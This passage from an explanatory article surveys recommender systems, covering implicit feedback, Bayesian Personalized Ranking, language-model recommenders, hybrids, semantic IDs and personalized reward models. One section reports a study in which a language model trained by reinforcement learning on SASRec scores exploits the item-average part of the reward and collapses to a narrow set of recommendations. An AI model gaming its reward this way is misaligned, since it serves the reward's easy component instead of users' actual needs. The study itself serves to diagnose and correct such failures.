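| About five named films, established service | film titles or a description | roughly a tie | Sanner and colleagues |
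| Five ratings per person, varied scores | ratings and reviews | language model | Ryu and Yanaka |
| Five ratings per person, nearly all high | ratings and reviews | the person's own average | Ryu and Yanaka |
| Well under a million interactions, weak retrieval | choices and item text | no clear winner | Wang |
| Under about 0.3 million interactions (Goodreads) or 0.8 million (Amazon) | choices, reviews and item descriptions | language model | Cruz and colleagues |
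| Over about 1 million interactions (Goodreads) or 10 million (Amazon) | choices, reviews and item descriptions | matrix factorization, or better still a combination | Cruz and colleagues |
| Millions of users with long histories | behavior and written profiles | behavioral vectors, with a small gain from text | Damianou |

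## What do clicks and views add, and how do they mislead?

A recommender can learn personal taste from clicks, views and purchases. But they only show what people did with the options in front of them, which may differ from what they like or what they would say they want.

### What a missing click means

A viewing log doesn't record dislikes the way a one-star rating does. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) describe a recommender they built for a television service from viewing records alone. They point out that someone who never watched a show may dislike it, not know it exists, or have been busy when it was on.

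Recorded purchases and views can mislead too, because people buy books as gifts and fall asleep with the television on. Someone may also watch their favorite film once but tune in every week to a series they merely like. Hu and colleagues therefore use the number of views to estimate how confident the system can be that a person likes something, not how much they like it.

Exposure bias arises when a recommender treats items that people never saw as items they turned down. Suppose there are two films, and half of the people who see each one play it. If the service shows the first film to 1,000 people and the second to 100, it records 500 plays and 50. The first film looks ten times as popular, so the service shows it more often and the gap grows. If the service also records who saw each film, it can calculate that people play both at the same rate. *Rushes* largely avoids this problem because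 Xu and colleagues logged every option a player could choose.

### Giving each cell a weight

Matrix factorization for ratings uses only the filled cells of the table. In a viewing log, every filled cell means "watched", so a model could fit them all perfectly by predicting 1 for everyone and everything. Hu and colleagues use every cell instead. They set *p* to 1 if the person watched the show and 0 if not, then search for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

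sum over all cells of *c* × (*p* − user vector · item vector)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the learned numbers)

The weight *c* depends on the number of views:

*c* = 1 + α × count

Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. This gives a weight of 1 to a show the person never watched, 41 to a show watched once, and 121 to a show watched three times. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a show. The cell adds 121 × 0.4² = 19.4 to the total if the person watched the show three times, but only 1 × 0.6² = 0.36 if they never watched it. High predictions for unwatched shows therefore add little to the total, so the model can still recommend them.

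Using every cell makes the calculation much bigger. The television data covered about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programs, or about 5 billion cells, of which only 32 million contained any viewing. Alternating least squares can still handle this because much of the calculation is shared. When it solves for the user vectors, it gives every cell a weight of 1 and computes that part once for all users. It then adds the extra weight for the few shows each person watched.

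Hu and colleagues trained their models on four weeks of viewing and tested them on the following week. They left out shows the person had already watched, because repeats are easy to predict. The score is the average position of the shows people watched in their ranked lists, where 0% is the top and random guessing gives 50%. The factorization models in this table use 100 numbers per user:

| Method | Average position |
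|---|---|
| Popularity baseline | 16.5% |
| Factorization of the raw counts | 13.4% |
| Nearest neighbors | 10.7% |
| Factorization of watched or not, equal weights | 10.5% |
| Factorization of watched or not, weighted | 8.6% |

The researchers used a logarithmic version of the weight in this test because some recorders had run so long that the counts reached the hundreds. With their settings, three views count only about 6% more than one. The improvement from 10.5% to 8.6% therefore probably came mostly from giving views more weight than missing views, and much less from counting repeats.

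They also reduced the weight of consecutive shows on the same channel, since the viewer might have left the room. The third show in a row counted half as much, and the fifth hardly at all. Even so, predictions were about as accurate for light viewers as for heavy ones, except for people with almost no history. Hu and colleagues suggest that the heaviest viewing came from televisions shared by several people, so one user vector had to represent a whole household.

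### Comparing pairs of items

Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a method from 2009, learns from pairs of items. The older approach predicts a 1 or a 0 for each item, and Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) object in *BPR* that it labels as 0 exactly the items a recommender will later have to rank. A model flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly would score all of these items 0 and so could not rank them. Only the penalty on large parameter values prevents this.

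Their method uses triples, each made up of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. It looks for the vectors that make this total as large as possible:

sum over triples of ln σ(score of chosen item − score of unchosen item) − λ × (sum of the squares of all the learned numbers)

In matrix factorization, each score is the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the user prefers the chosen item. If the chosen item scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2, the probability is 0.73 and its logarithm is −0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and its logarithm is −1.31. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors in proportion to 1 minus the probability, so its correction is about 2.7 times as large when the pair is in the wrong order.

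The method never pairs two unchosen items, so training doesn't force the model to score them equally. But the method still assumes that a person prefers each chosen item to every unchosen one, including items the person never saw, so it doesn't remove exposure bias.

Rendle and colleagues tested the method on purchases from an online shop and on a sample of Netflix data without the star ratings. It ranked items better than weighted factorization on both. On the Netflix data, it needed only 8 numbers per user to do about as well as the weighted method did with 128. However, they measured success with AUC, which their formula closely approximates, so the test suited their method. The Netflix test also measured how well the method predicted which films a person would rate, whether or not they liked them.

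The same experiment gives good evidence that behavior contains information about individual preferences. The researchers calculated an upper limit on the AUC of any method that gives everyone the same ranking, even one built with the test answers. On the Netflix data, this limit was about 0.88, and a simple nearest-neighbor method beat it.

### Can a language model read a viewing log?

A language model can process a viewing log as text, but it has no information about how often people on a particular service play what they see. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Netflix, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to predict whether a viewer would play something from a row of homepage titles or skip the row. The prompt included the titles, the time, the device and the viewer's recent history.

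The researchers counted a row as skipped if the viewer scrolled past it and played something further down. This is better than treating every unplayed title as a rejection, but people looking for a particular show may scroll past other rows without reading them.

The test data were balanced between plays and skips, but the untrained model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip". When the researchers asked whether the viewer would skip the row, the ratio rose to 20. Training on viewers' actual behavior helped much more than changing the prompt:

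| Version of the model | "Play" predictions per "skip" | Improvement in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 3.01 | – |
| Untrained, reasons first | 0.79 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 1.79 | 12% |
| Trained to prefer correct answers to wrong ones | 0.70 | 28% |
| Both kinds of training, direct answer | 0.78 | 31% |
| Both kinds of training, reasons first | 1.05 | 32% |

F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and the version used here averages the scores for plays and skips. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the correct answer. Direct preference optimization also uses the wrong answer, and trains the model to make the correct one more probable by comparison. The best model trained this way or by fine-tuning matched Netflix's production model, a neural network that uses many hand-designed features of the viewer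 and the titles.

Having the model give reasons added little once it had trained on viewers' behavior. Explanations could also be misleading. When the researchers asked a more capable language model to explain why a viewer would play a row, and then why the same viewer would skip it, both explanations were consistent with the facts in 960 of 1,246 cases. One might cite the light comedies a viewer had watched recently, and the other a longer history of intense dramas. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence for a prediction, although the model might not contradict itself if it weren't asked to argue both sides.

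### Written summaries and exploratory viewers

A language model can also summarize a person's history for a conventional recommender to use. In *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, a September 2026 study from Comcast, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues compared these summaries with a simple average of what each person had watched, using 10,000 viewers and about 240,000 programs. For the averaged profile, a text encoder turned the title and description of each watched program into a vector, and the system averaged the vectors. For the written profile, a language model summarized the same history and the encoder turned the summary into a vector. The same type of neural network then scored every program against the profile.

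This table shows how the written profile scored relative to the averaged one:

| Viewers | Share of viewers | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 82% | −32% | −28% |
| Exploratory | 18% | +19% | +32% |

For exploratory viewers, the gain in NDCG@10 was statistically significant, but the gain in Recall@10 was not. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that an average stays close to the programs a person has already watched, while a summary describes broader themes that new programs may share.

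The way Sabouri and colleagues divided the viewers could also explain some of the difference. Viewers counted as habitual if they watched anything in the test period that they had watched before, and as exploratory otherwise. Part of the averaged profile's advantage may therefore come from recommending repeats, which Hu and colleagues left out of their test. Sabouri and colleagues also found that people with short histories, who have fewer chances to repeat a program, were more often exploratory. The written profile may have helped exploratory viewers partly because there was less data on them.

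With written profiles, the system also recommended about 80% fewer distinct programs across all viewers, and the ones it recommended were more popular. Sabouri and colleagues suggest this happens because language models learn from text that discusses popular titles much more than obscure ones.

*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, which uses the same data, suggests saving money by writing summaries only for exploratory viewers. A service would first have to identify these viewers, and the length and variety of a person's history only weakly predict who is exploratory. Both kinds of profile rely on program descriptions, so neither study shows whether such profiles would beat collaborative filtering.

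### Does behavior show what people want?

A revealed preference is one that researchers infer from a person's choices, while a stated preference is what the person says they want. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected both from 60 readers. Each reader answered 34 survey questions about their reading habits and tastes, then read 100 pairs of short passages and picked the better one in each pair.

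A small language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but adding them didn't reliably improve on a model trained only on the reader's own choices, perhaps partly because the questions were very general. Two readers can both say that original style is very important and still disagree about which passage has it.

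*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar problem with ratings of chatbot responses. The study analyzed data from 1,396 people who had first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. These importance ratings didn't improve predictions of which responses each person would prefer. More specific statements were slightly more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they rated responses in other conversations, but using this feedback raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

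However, people who said a quality was generally important to them tended to give higher ratings to chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it. Part of the difficulty was finding a measurable feature of the text that matched what people meant by a word such as "factual".

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether a system that predicts behavior gives people what they say they want, whereas the studies above ask whether people's statements predict their choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users for a preregistered study. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the top ten from Twitter's usual feed, which ranked tweets by the chance that the user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. The users then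 saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Tweets from the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own randomized experiments had shown that the engagement feed increased the time people spent on the site. This is strong evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, at least for political posts on Twitter in 2023.

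Using stated preferences has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that agreed with the users' views.

Clicks and views cover almost everyone, take no extra effort from users, and reflect tastes that users may not be able to describe. They are well suited to predicting what someone will click next. What people say is more useful for learning what they dislike, why they chose something, or whether they were glad they saw it. If matrix factorization predicts clicks better than a language model does, it may still be no better at predicting what people would be glad to have seen.

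Both kinds of signal vary widely in quality. Lingering on an angry tweet and carefully choosing between two passages both count as revealed preferences, but the careful choice is much better evidence of what someone likes. Among stated preferences, a judgment about one tweet is easier to use than a general statement about taste. A service can use such judgments to decide which behavior to trust. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement only as far as it predicts what users say they want.

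## Do combinations of the two methods work better?

In offline tests, which score predictions against past choices, combinations of collaborative filtering and language models often beat either one alone. Tests on real users have also found gains, but most don't show how much the language model contributed.

Hybrids differ mainly in where the two kinds of information meet:

| Design | What makes the final prediction |
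|---|---|
| Text vectors feed a collaborative model | the collaborative model |
| A language model generates item codes built from text | the language model, trained on recorded choices |
| Collaborative vectors go into a language model's prompt | the language model |
| A language model edits or summarizes a person's history | a conventional recommender |
| Collaborative scores reward a language model during training | the language model |

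### Text vectors in a collaborative model

Matrix factorization learns each item vector from nothing but recorded choices. TextGCN, which Chernov, Wahab and Novitskij (2025), in *Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP*, introduced, starts from the item's title instead:

1. An OpenAI text model turns each title into a vector of 3,072 numbers.
2. The program averages the vectors of the items a person chose, which gives a user vector.
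3. It recalculates each item's vector from the vectors of the people who chose it, and each person's vector from their items. It can repeat this several times.
4. It averages the original vectors with the recalculated ones and recommends the items whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the person's.

Suppose two books have unrelated titles, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is zero. One customer bought both, and nobody else bought either. The customer's vector is (0.5, 0.5). After one round of step 3, each book's new vector is (0.35, 0.35), and averaging it with the original gives (0.68, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.68). The one shared customer has raised the books' similarity to 0.49.

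None of this requires training. A second version, TextGCN-MLP, adds a small neural network that learns from recorded choices how to adjust the finished vectors. AlphaRec, an earlier system, puts the trained network before the mixing step. Chernov and colleagues compared them on Amazon data, using NDCG on the first 20 items:

| Method | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors alone | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
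| Matrix factorization | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Best collaborative method without text | 0.098 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| TextGCN, no training | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| AlphaRec | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| TextGCN-MLP | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.088 |

TextGCN-MLP scored two to four times as high as text alone. It also more than doubled matrix factorization's score, but matrix factorization did so badly here that it is a poor baseline. TextGCN-MLP beat the best collaborative method without text by 12% on books, 25% on films and 39% on games.

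The next test used three new product categories. Untrained TextGCN, which still used the new customers' purchases for its averages, beat LightGCN even though LightGCN had been trained on those categories. Its NDCG was 48% higher on musical instruments and about twice as high on office products. TextGCN-MLP, which had not been trained on the new categories, lost most of its advantage, probably because its network had learned patterns specific to films, games and books.

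Text helps most with items that few people have chosen. *PACERec* (2026) describes a similar hybrid. Replacing its text-based item vectors with ordinary learned ones reduced NDCG@10 on rare items by 73–86%. Giving text similarity more weight in the final score helped rare items further, but too much weight lowered accuracy across the whole catalog.

### Items as codes that a language model writes

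A language model that recommends by writing out titles can invent products or confuse two with similar names. Giving each item its own arbitrary token prevents that confusion, but the tokens don't show which items are alike. A semantic ID is a compromise. It is a short series of codes derived from the item's description, so similar items share some codes.

TIGER, the system that introduced semantic IDs to recommendation, builds each ID in stages. A text model turns an item's description into a vector, say (0.9, 0.4). The program finds the nearest of 256 learned reference vectors, perhaps number 17 at (1.0, 0.2), and subtracts it, which leaves (−0.1, 0.2). It then matches this remainder against a second set of 256 vectors, and the next remainder against a third. The item's ID might be 17-203-88. Three levels allow 16.8 million combinations.

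The recommender reads a person's history as a series of these codes and learns to generate the next item's codes. If it gives 17 a probability of 0.5, then 203 a probability of 0.4, and then 88 a probability of 0.9, the item's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The program can block any combination that doesn't belong to a real item.

The text shapes the codes and the recorded choices train the model, so a semantic-ID system is already a hybrid. Some versions also use collaborative filtering to build the codes, so that items with the same audience get similar ones. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* compares eleven such systems with SASRec on the same data. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores:

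| Method | Video games | Short videos | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| TIGER | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| TIGER with collaborative codes (LETTER) | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| OneRec | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| SEATER | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| RPG | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

No system performed best on all three. TIGER did much better than SASRec on games but much worse on short videos. OneRec, whose design comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, beat SASRec only on games. RPG beat SASRec on all three, but this is a modest result because SASRec has often lost to simpler methods in other tests.

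Adding collaborative information to TIGER's codes raised its score by about a third on short videos and Yelp but lowered it slightly on games. The researchers suggest that collaborative patterns help when they agree with the items' content and add noise when they don't. Using a larger language model didn't reliably help either. With OneRec-style codes, replacing a small model with a large one cut NDCG@10 on games from 0.028 to 0.017, perhaps because the large one overfitted.

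The comparison may be unfair to semantic IDs because it left out items with no recorded choices. One of the main reasons to use semantic IDs is that a new product gets meaningful codes from its description on its first day. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also put semantic IDs into conventional ranking models, where they improved predictions for new items.

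### Collaborative vectors in a language model

Another design gives the language model the vectors that a collaborative model has already learned. A language model converts every word of its prompt into a vector, so a user vector can take the place of a word if it has the right length. If the user vector has 64 numbers and the language model's word vectors have 4,096, a small trained network, called a projection, converts the 64 numbers into 4,096. During training, the language model learns what the new "word" implies about the person's next choice. RGCF-XRec, described in *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (Anwaar, Khan and colleagues, 2026), uses such a projection and also trains the model on written reasoning so that it can explain its recommendations.

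The design makes sense because a user vector compresses what thousands of other people's choices imply about one person, and no prompt could hold all of those choices. But the language model has to be trained on recorded choices before it can use the vectors.

CoRRe, a system in *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026), avoids that training by adding collaborative information after the language model has answered. It turns the model's suggestion into a vector, adjusts the vector's direction using product titles and records of which products people buy together, adjusts its length for popularity, and looks up the closest products in the catalog. CoRRe beat every other training-free method tested, by up to 132%. It ranked first against trained systems on sports goods and toys, and second on beauty products. Two rival methods put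 retrieved information in the prompt instead and gained little.

Removing either the titles or the purchase records made CoRRe less accurate, so it was using both. Removing the popularity adjustment also made it substantially less accurate. The language model had therefore been weaker partly because it lacked information about what people buy in general, rather than about the individual.

### Language models that edit a person's history

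A person's viewing history can include films that someone else picked. In *Post-Training Denoising of User Profiles with LLMs in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, Dervishaj, Maistro and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find and remove such items. They first trained MultVAE, a neural form of collaborative filtering, and didn't change it afterwards. For each person, they held back the last two items. They gave the language model earlier items from the person's history, the second-to-last item and the rank MultVAE gave that item, and asked it to improve the rank by deleting one or two items. If the rank improved, the researchers kept the deletion and tested whether MultVAE now predicted the last item better. About half the time the rank didn't improve, and they restored the original history.

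Across all users, the best versions raised NDCG@20 by 2.9% on MovieLens and 4.9% on Amazon music. Among people whose histories changed, the share whose top 20 included the right item rose by as much as 13%. Results on Yelp were weaker, possibly because the language models' output more often included items that weren't in the user's history.

It isn't clear that the gain required a language model. The edited histories had an advantage over the originals because the researchers used each person's second-to-last choice to decide which edits to keep. They also tested every possible deletion against that same choice, without using a language model. Among people whose histories changed, this method did better than the language models on Amazon music, but some language models beat it on MovieLens and Yelp. On MovieLens, deleting the two most popular items from each person's history raised NDCG@20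 by 1.7%, more than half of the best language model's gain.

Replacing a viewer's history with a written summary is a more drastic change. In the Comcast data, summaries did worse than a plain average for most viewers. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* also reports that each viewer's list became slightly more varied, but the lists became more alike because the system as a whole recommended far fewer programs.

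### Collaborative scores as a reward

A similar narrowing can happen when collaborative filtering trains the language model. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small language model first learned to recommend from recorded purchases. Reinforcement learning then trained it further, using scores from a fixed, already trained SASRec model as the reward. The language model suggested 16 items for a customer, SASRec scored each one, and the training made the higher-scoring suggestions more likely.

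SASRec's score is appealing because it gives partial credit for plausible suggestions, whereas purchase records only show whether a suggestion was the item the customer bought next. But the language model began to recommend a much narrower range of items. On sports products, the number of different items it ranked first for at least one customer fell from 840 to 169.

SASRec's own recommendations weren't that narrow. When it ranked the sports catalog directly, its top picks included 1,356 different items. The researchers traced the problem to the item mean in each score, which is the average score SASRec gives that item across customers. Suppose a bestselling tent averages 5.0 and a specialist climbing rope averages 1.0. For a customer who climbs, SASRec might score the tent 5.2 and the rope 3.0, so the raw reward favors the tent. After the researchers subtract the averages, the tent gets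 0.2 and the rope gets 2.0, so the reward favors the rope.

They also tried dividing the result by the standard deviation of each item's scores across customers. If this is 0.5 for the tent and 2.0 for the rope, the rewards become 0.4 and 1.0. This stops items with widely varying scores from dominating.

The table shows the results with semantic IDs. The hit rate is the share of customers whose next purchase was among the model's first ten recommendations:

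| Reward | Beauty: different top items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different top items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Collaborative score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item averages only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Score minus item average, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |
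| Exact matches, adjusted for rank | 1,659 | 8.8% | 788 | 5.0% |

On sports products, rescaling gave 9.8 times as many different top items as the raw score did. Both corrections also increased variety when the reward came from three other collaborative models and, on beauty products, with two other language models. These results are strong evidence that the item averages contributed to the collapse. A likely reason is that the averages are the easiest part of the reward to learn, since shifting toward high-average items raises the reward for every customer.

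The corrections did much less for accuracy. In the table, every version trained on SASRec's scores, raw or corrected, had a lower hit rate than before reinforcement learning, while the simpler reward for exact matches raised it. On beauty products, however, two other language models became more accurate when trained on the raw scores, though their recommendations narrowed. When each item had a single arbitrary token instead, training on the corrected scores did raise the hit rate, but only from 9.0% to at most 9.04% on beauty and from 4.9% to 5.1% on sports. The language model may have had little to learn from SASRec, whose own hit rates, 7.0% and 3.8%, were lower than the language model's before the second round began.

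Item averages also carry some useful information. Giving every customer the same list, ranked by SASRec's averages, produced a hit rate of 1.3% on beauty products, about ten times what random guessing would achieve. Subtracting the averages removes that information from the reward, so it is better suited to a service that wants to recommend more of its catalog than to one that only wants the next click.

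### Does it help to reason in writing?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps a great deal in mathematics but has often made recommendations worse. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025), which compared 23 kinds of prompt across eight datasets and 12 models, found that step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy. *Why Thinking Hurts?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that recommenders built on semantic IDs performed up to 25% worse with their reasoning mode switched on.

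Part of the problem is that nobody has records of what viewers thought before they pressed play, so researchers usually have a larger model write the reasoning for the training examples. In the Netflix study, Ziabari and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model on explanations written by a stronger one made the small model's direct answers worse.

Researchers can discard bad explanations if they can recognize them. *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales* (2026) notes that when a model chooses from a short list, researchers can check whether its reasoning led to the right item. When the model generates an item from the whole catalog, they commonly judge the text of the reasoning instead, and a fluent explanation can pass that check even if it doesn't help predict anything.

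*Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction of the right item. Earlier reasoning methods had helped on some datasets and hurt on others, but reasoning trained with this reward helped consistently. Even so, some accurate statements about a person's tastes didn't improve the prediction. For example, a model can correctly write that someone likes slow crime dramas and still fail to predict the right title.

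Good reasoning for this task may also be short. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), the model's reasoning got shorter as training on ranking results made the model more accurate. In the Tencent study *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026), Su, Kong and colleagues removed the written reasoning entirely. During training, a small added module refined the language model's internal state over several steps, and each step had to predict the start of the right item's code. The researchers then discarded the module, and the model kept its improved accuracy.

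### What live tests show

In a live test, a service randomly gives some users the new system and others the old one, so it can measure what people do with recommendations they actually see. Three tests from 2026 report gains:

| System | Where and how long | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge and Branch | US shopping feed, two weeks | the same feed without it | clicks +0.54%, paid orders +0.62%, sales value +0.40% |
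| OneLatent | Kuaishou local-services ads, seven days | the existing production system | ads shown +2.6%, ad spending +5.2% |
| HF-SID | AMap places to visit, one week | an older semantic-ID system | conversion rate +6.0% to +6.7%, click rate +0.3% to +0.7% |

*Merge and Branch* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a language model adds anything to an established recommender. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on more than 100 million examples and used it as an additional source of candidates for a feed with over 100 million users. The gains were under 1% but all statistically significant, and on a service of that size they represent a lot of orders. People also clicked on and bought from slightly more categories they hadn't visited in the previous month, which fits the idea that item text helps a model look beyond recent clicks. But an extra source of candidates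 without a language model might have produced some of the same gain.

*OneLatent* (2026) measures how an entire new system affects advertising, and higher ad spending doesn't show that viewers liked what they saw. The AMap test in *HF-SID* (2026) fairly compares two ways to build item codes, but both use semantic IDs, so it can't show whether either would beat collaborative filtering.

When a recommender that combines the two methods improves, the gain may not come from the language model. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a recommender for the software company Autodesk that can use language-model features. In a live test, it did significantly better than the old system, which was a set of hand-written rules, but the language-model features were switched off. The test therefore showed that learning from behavior beats fixed rules. A two-week YouTube Music experiment in *Explainable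 Recommendations at Scale* (2026) changed both the artists offered and the explanations beside them, so either change could account for a difference between the groups.

### When does a combination add information?

Combining two predictors helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two methods have the same root mean square error, *E*, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The error of their average is

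*E* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If each method is off by one star and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions only reduces the error to 0.97 stars. If the correlation is 0.2, the error falls to 0.77 stars.

The correlation tends to be high when both methods draw on the same record, as with Spotify's written taste profiles. In Wang's tests, blending a language model's ranking with one from collaborative filtering only matched the score of collaborative filtering alone. Cruz and colleagues did improve results by combining recorded choices with customer reviews, which are a separate source.

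An independent source also has to be accurate enough to be worth adding. Text vectors are weak predictors by themselves, but they improved collaborative models because they carry information about items that few people have chosen. The same text adds much less for an item with thousands of recorded choices. Using SASRec's scores as a reward was a problem because the language model that learned from them already predicted choices better than SASRec did.

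Combining the two methods can also lose information. Reinforcement learning on raw scores reduced SASRec's varied recommendations to a narrow list of favorites, and written summaries narrowed viewing histories in a similar way. Measuring only accuracy can miss this loss. On beauty products, the hit rate barely changed while the number of different top items fell by more than a third. A service that combines the two methods therefore needs to check how many different items it recommends across all its users, as well as how often it is right.

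## How is a reward model fitted to each person?

A personalized reward model can give each person a user vector, as matrix factorization does, and multiply it by features of the response. The features have to come from the response's text because a chatbot rarely writes the same response twice. Developers learn from many people which features matter, and then need only a few answers from a new person to estimate their vector.

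### One score for everyone

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two responses' scores into a probability:

probability of preferring A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

This is the same σ as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking, so an option that scores one point higher than the other has a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Training searches for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

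The score in this standard model doesn't depend on who is judging. If 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and the model predicts that each person has a 70% chance of preferring the detailed answer. It treats the other 30% of choices as noise. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will then give everyone the detailed answer.

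Averaging can also produce something that nobody wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, simulated people who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. A robot trained on the standard reward went to a place that none of them wanted.

### A vector for each person

The factorized reward makes the score personal:

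score = user vector · response features

Suppose the features are detail and informality, and response A has 0.5 more detail and 0.4 more informality than response B. A user with the vector (1.2, −0.7) likes detail and dislikes informality. This user's score for A exceeds their score for B by 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.32, which gives a 58% chance of preferring A. For a user with the vector (−0.3, 0.9), the difference is −0.15 + 0.36 = 0.21, and the chance is 55%.

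Both users lean toward A, but for opposite reasons. If A instead had 0.5 more detail and 0.4 *less* informality, the first user's chance of preferring it would rise to 71% and the second's would fall to 38%. A standard reward model has to give both users the same prediction.

Training uses the same objective as Bayesian Personalized Ranking, with a rejected response in place of an item the user did not choose. The data are cleaner than clicks in one respect, because the person saw both options. The user offset cancels out because it adds the same amount to both scores. The model has no separate item offset either, so the features have to include any quality that everyone values, such as accuracy.

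### Why can't each response have its own vector?

Matrix factorization learns a film's vector from the ratings of many people, but often only one person judges a chatbot's response. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible items is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length. A vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces allows about 10^450 texts of 100 pieces. Nearly every response is therefore a new item, and a vector learned from its ID would stay at zero.

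LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) computes the features from text instead. It passes the prompt and response through an existing reward model and takes the 4,096 numbers that the model produces just before its final score. One person won't make enough comparisons to fit 4,096 weights. But if five combinations of those numbers capture most of the differences in taste, each person needs only five weights. Defining the combinations takes 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, which LoRe estimates using everyone's comparisons.

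This part of collaborative filtering carries over to chatbots. The model can learn the dimensions along which people's tastes differ, although it can't learn who liked a particular response.

### Shared rewards with personal weights

LoRe's features are basis rewards, each of which is a complete way of scoring a response. One might give higher scores to detailed responses and another to short ones. A person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so their personal score is a weighted average of the basis rewards. Because the weight on a reward for detail can't be negative, the model needs a separate basis reward for people who dislike detail.

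Bose and colleagues learn the basis rewards and the training users' weights together. They average the error within each user first, so a person with 1,000 comparisons counts no more than a person with 10. For a new user, they keep the basis rewards fixed and fit only the weights. They used 9 comparisons per new user on a dataset of simulated users, 50 on people's judgments of summaries, and about 4 on PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots.

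PReF, the system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows negative weights and is closer to ordinary matrix factorization. In its table, each row is a person, each column is a pair of responses, and each cell records which response the person preferred. Training has two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition of the table gives rough starting values for the user vectors and the features.
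2. A neural network learns to compute the features from text, while the program adjusts the user vectors to make the recorded choices more probable.

The first step matters because the user vectors and features multiply each other, so training can settle on a poor solution in which the user vectors carry little information. With random starting values, results varied much more between runs. Many different solutions also make identical predictions. For example, doubling every feature and halving every user vector leaves every score unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues added a penalty on large user vectors, which made training more stable.

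Once the features are fixed, finding a new user's vector is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best answer. PReF also selects each question to learn as much as possible from the answer. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of information about each of two features, and a new user has answered four questions in which only the first feature differed, by 1. If both choices were equally likely each time, each answer adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units, bringing the total to 2 units for the first feature and leaving 1 for the second. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by 1 in a single feature is 1 / √information, which is 0.71 for the first feature and 1 for the second. PReF therefore tests the second feature next, and can have a language model write two responses that differ in that feature.

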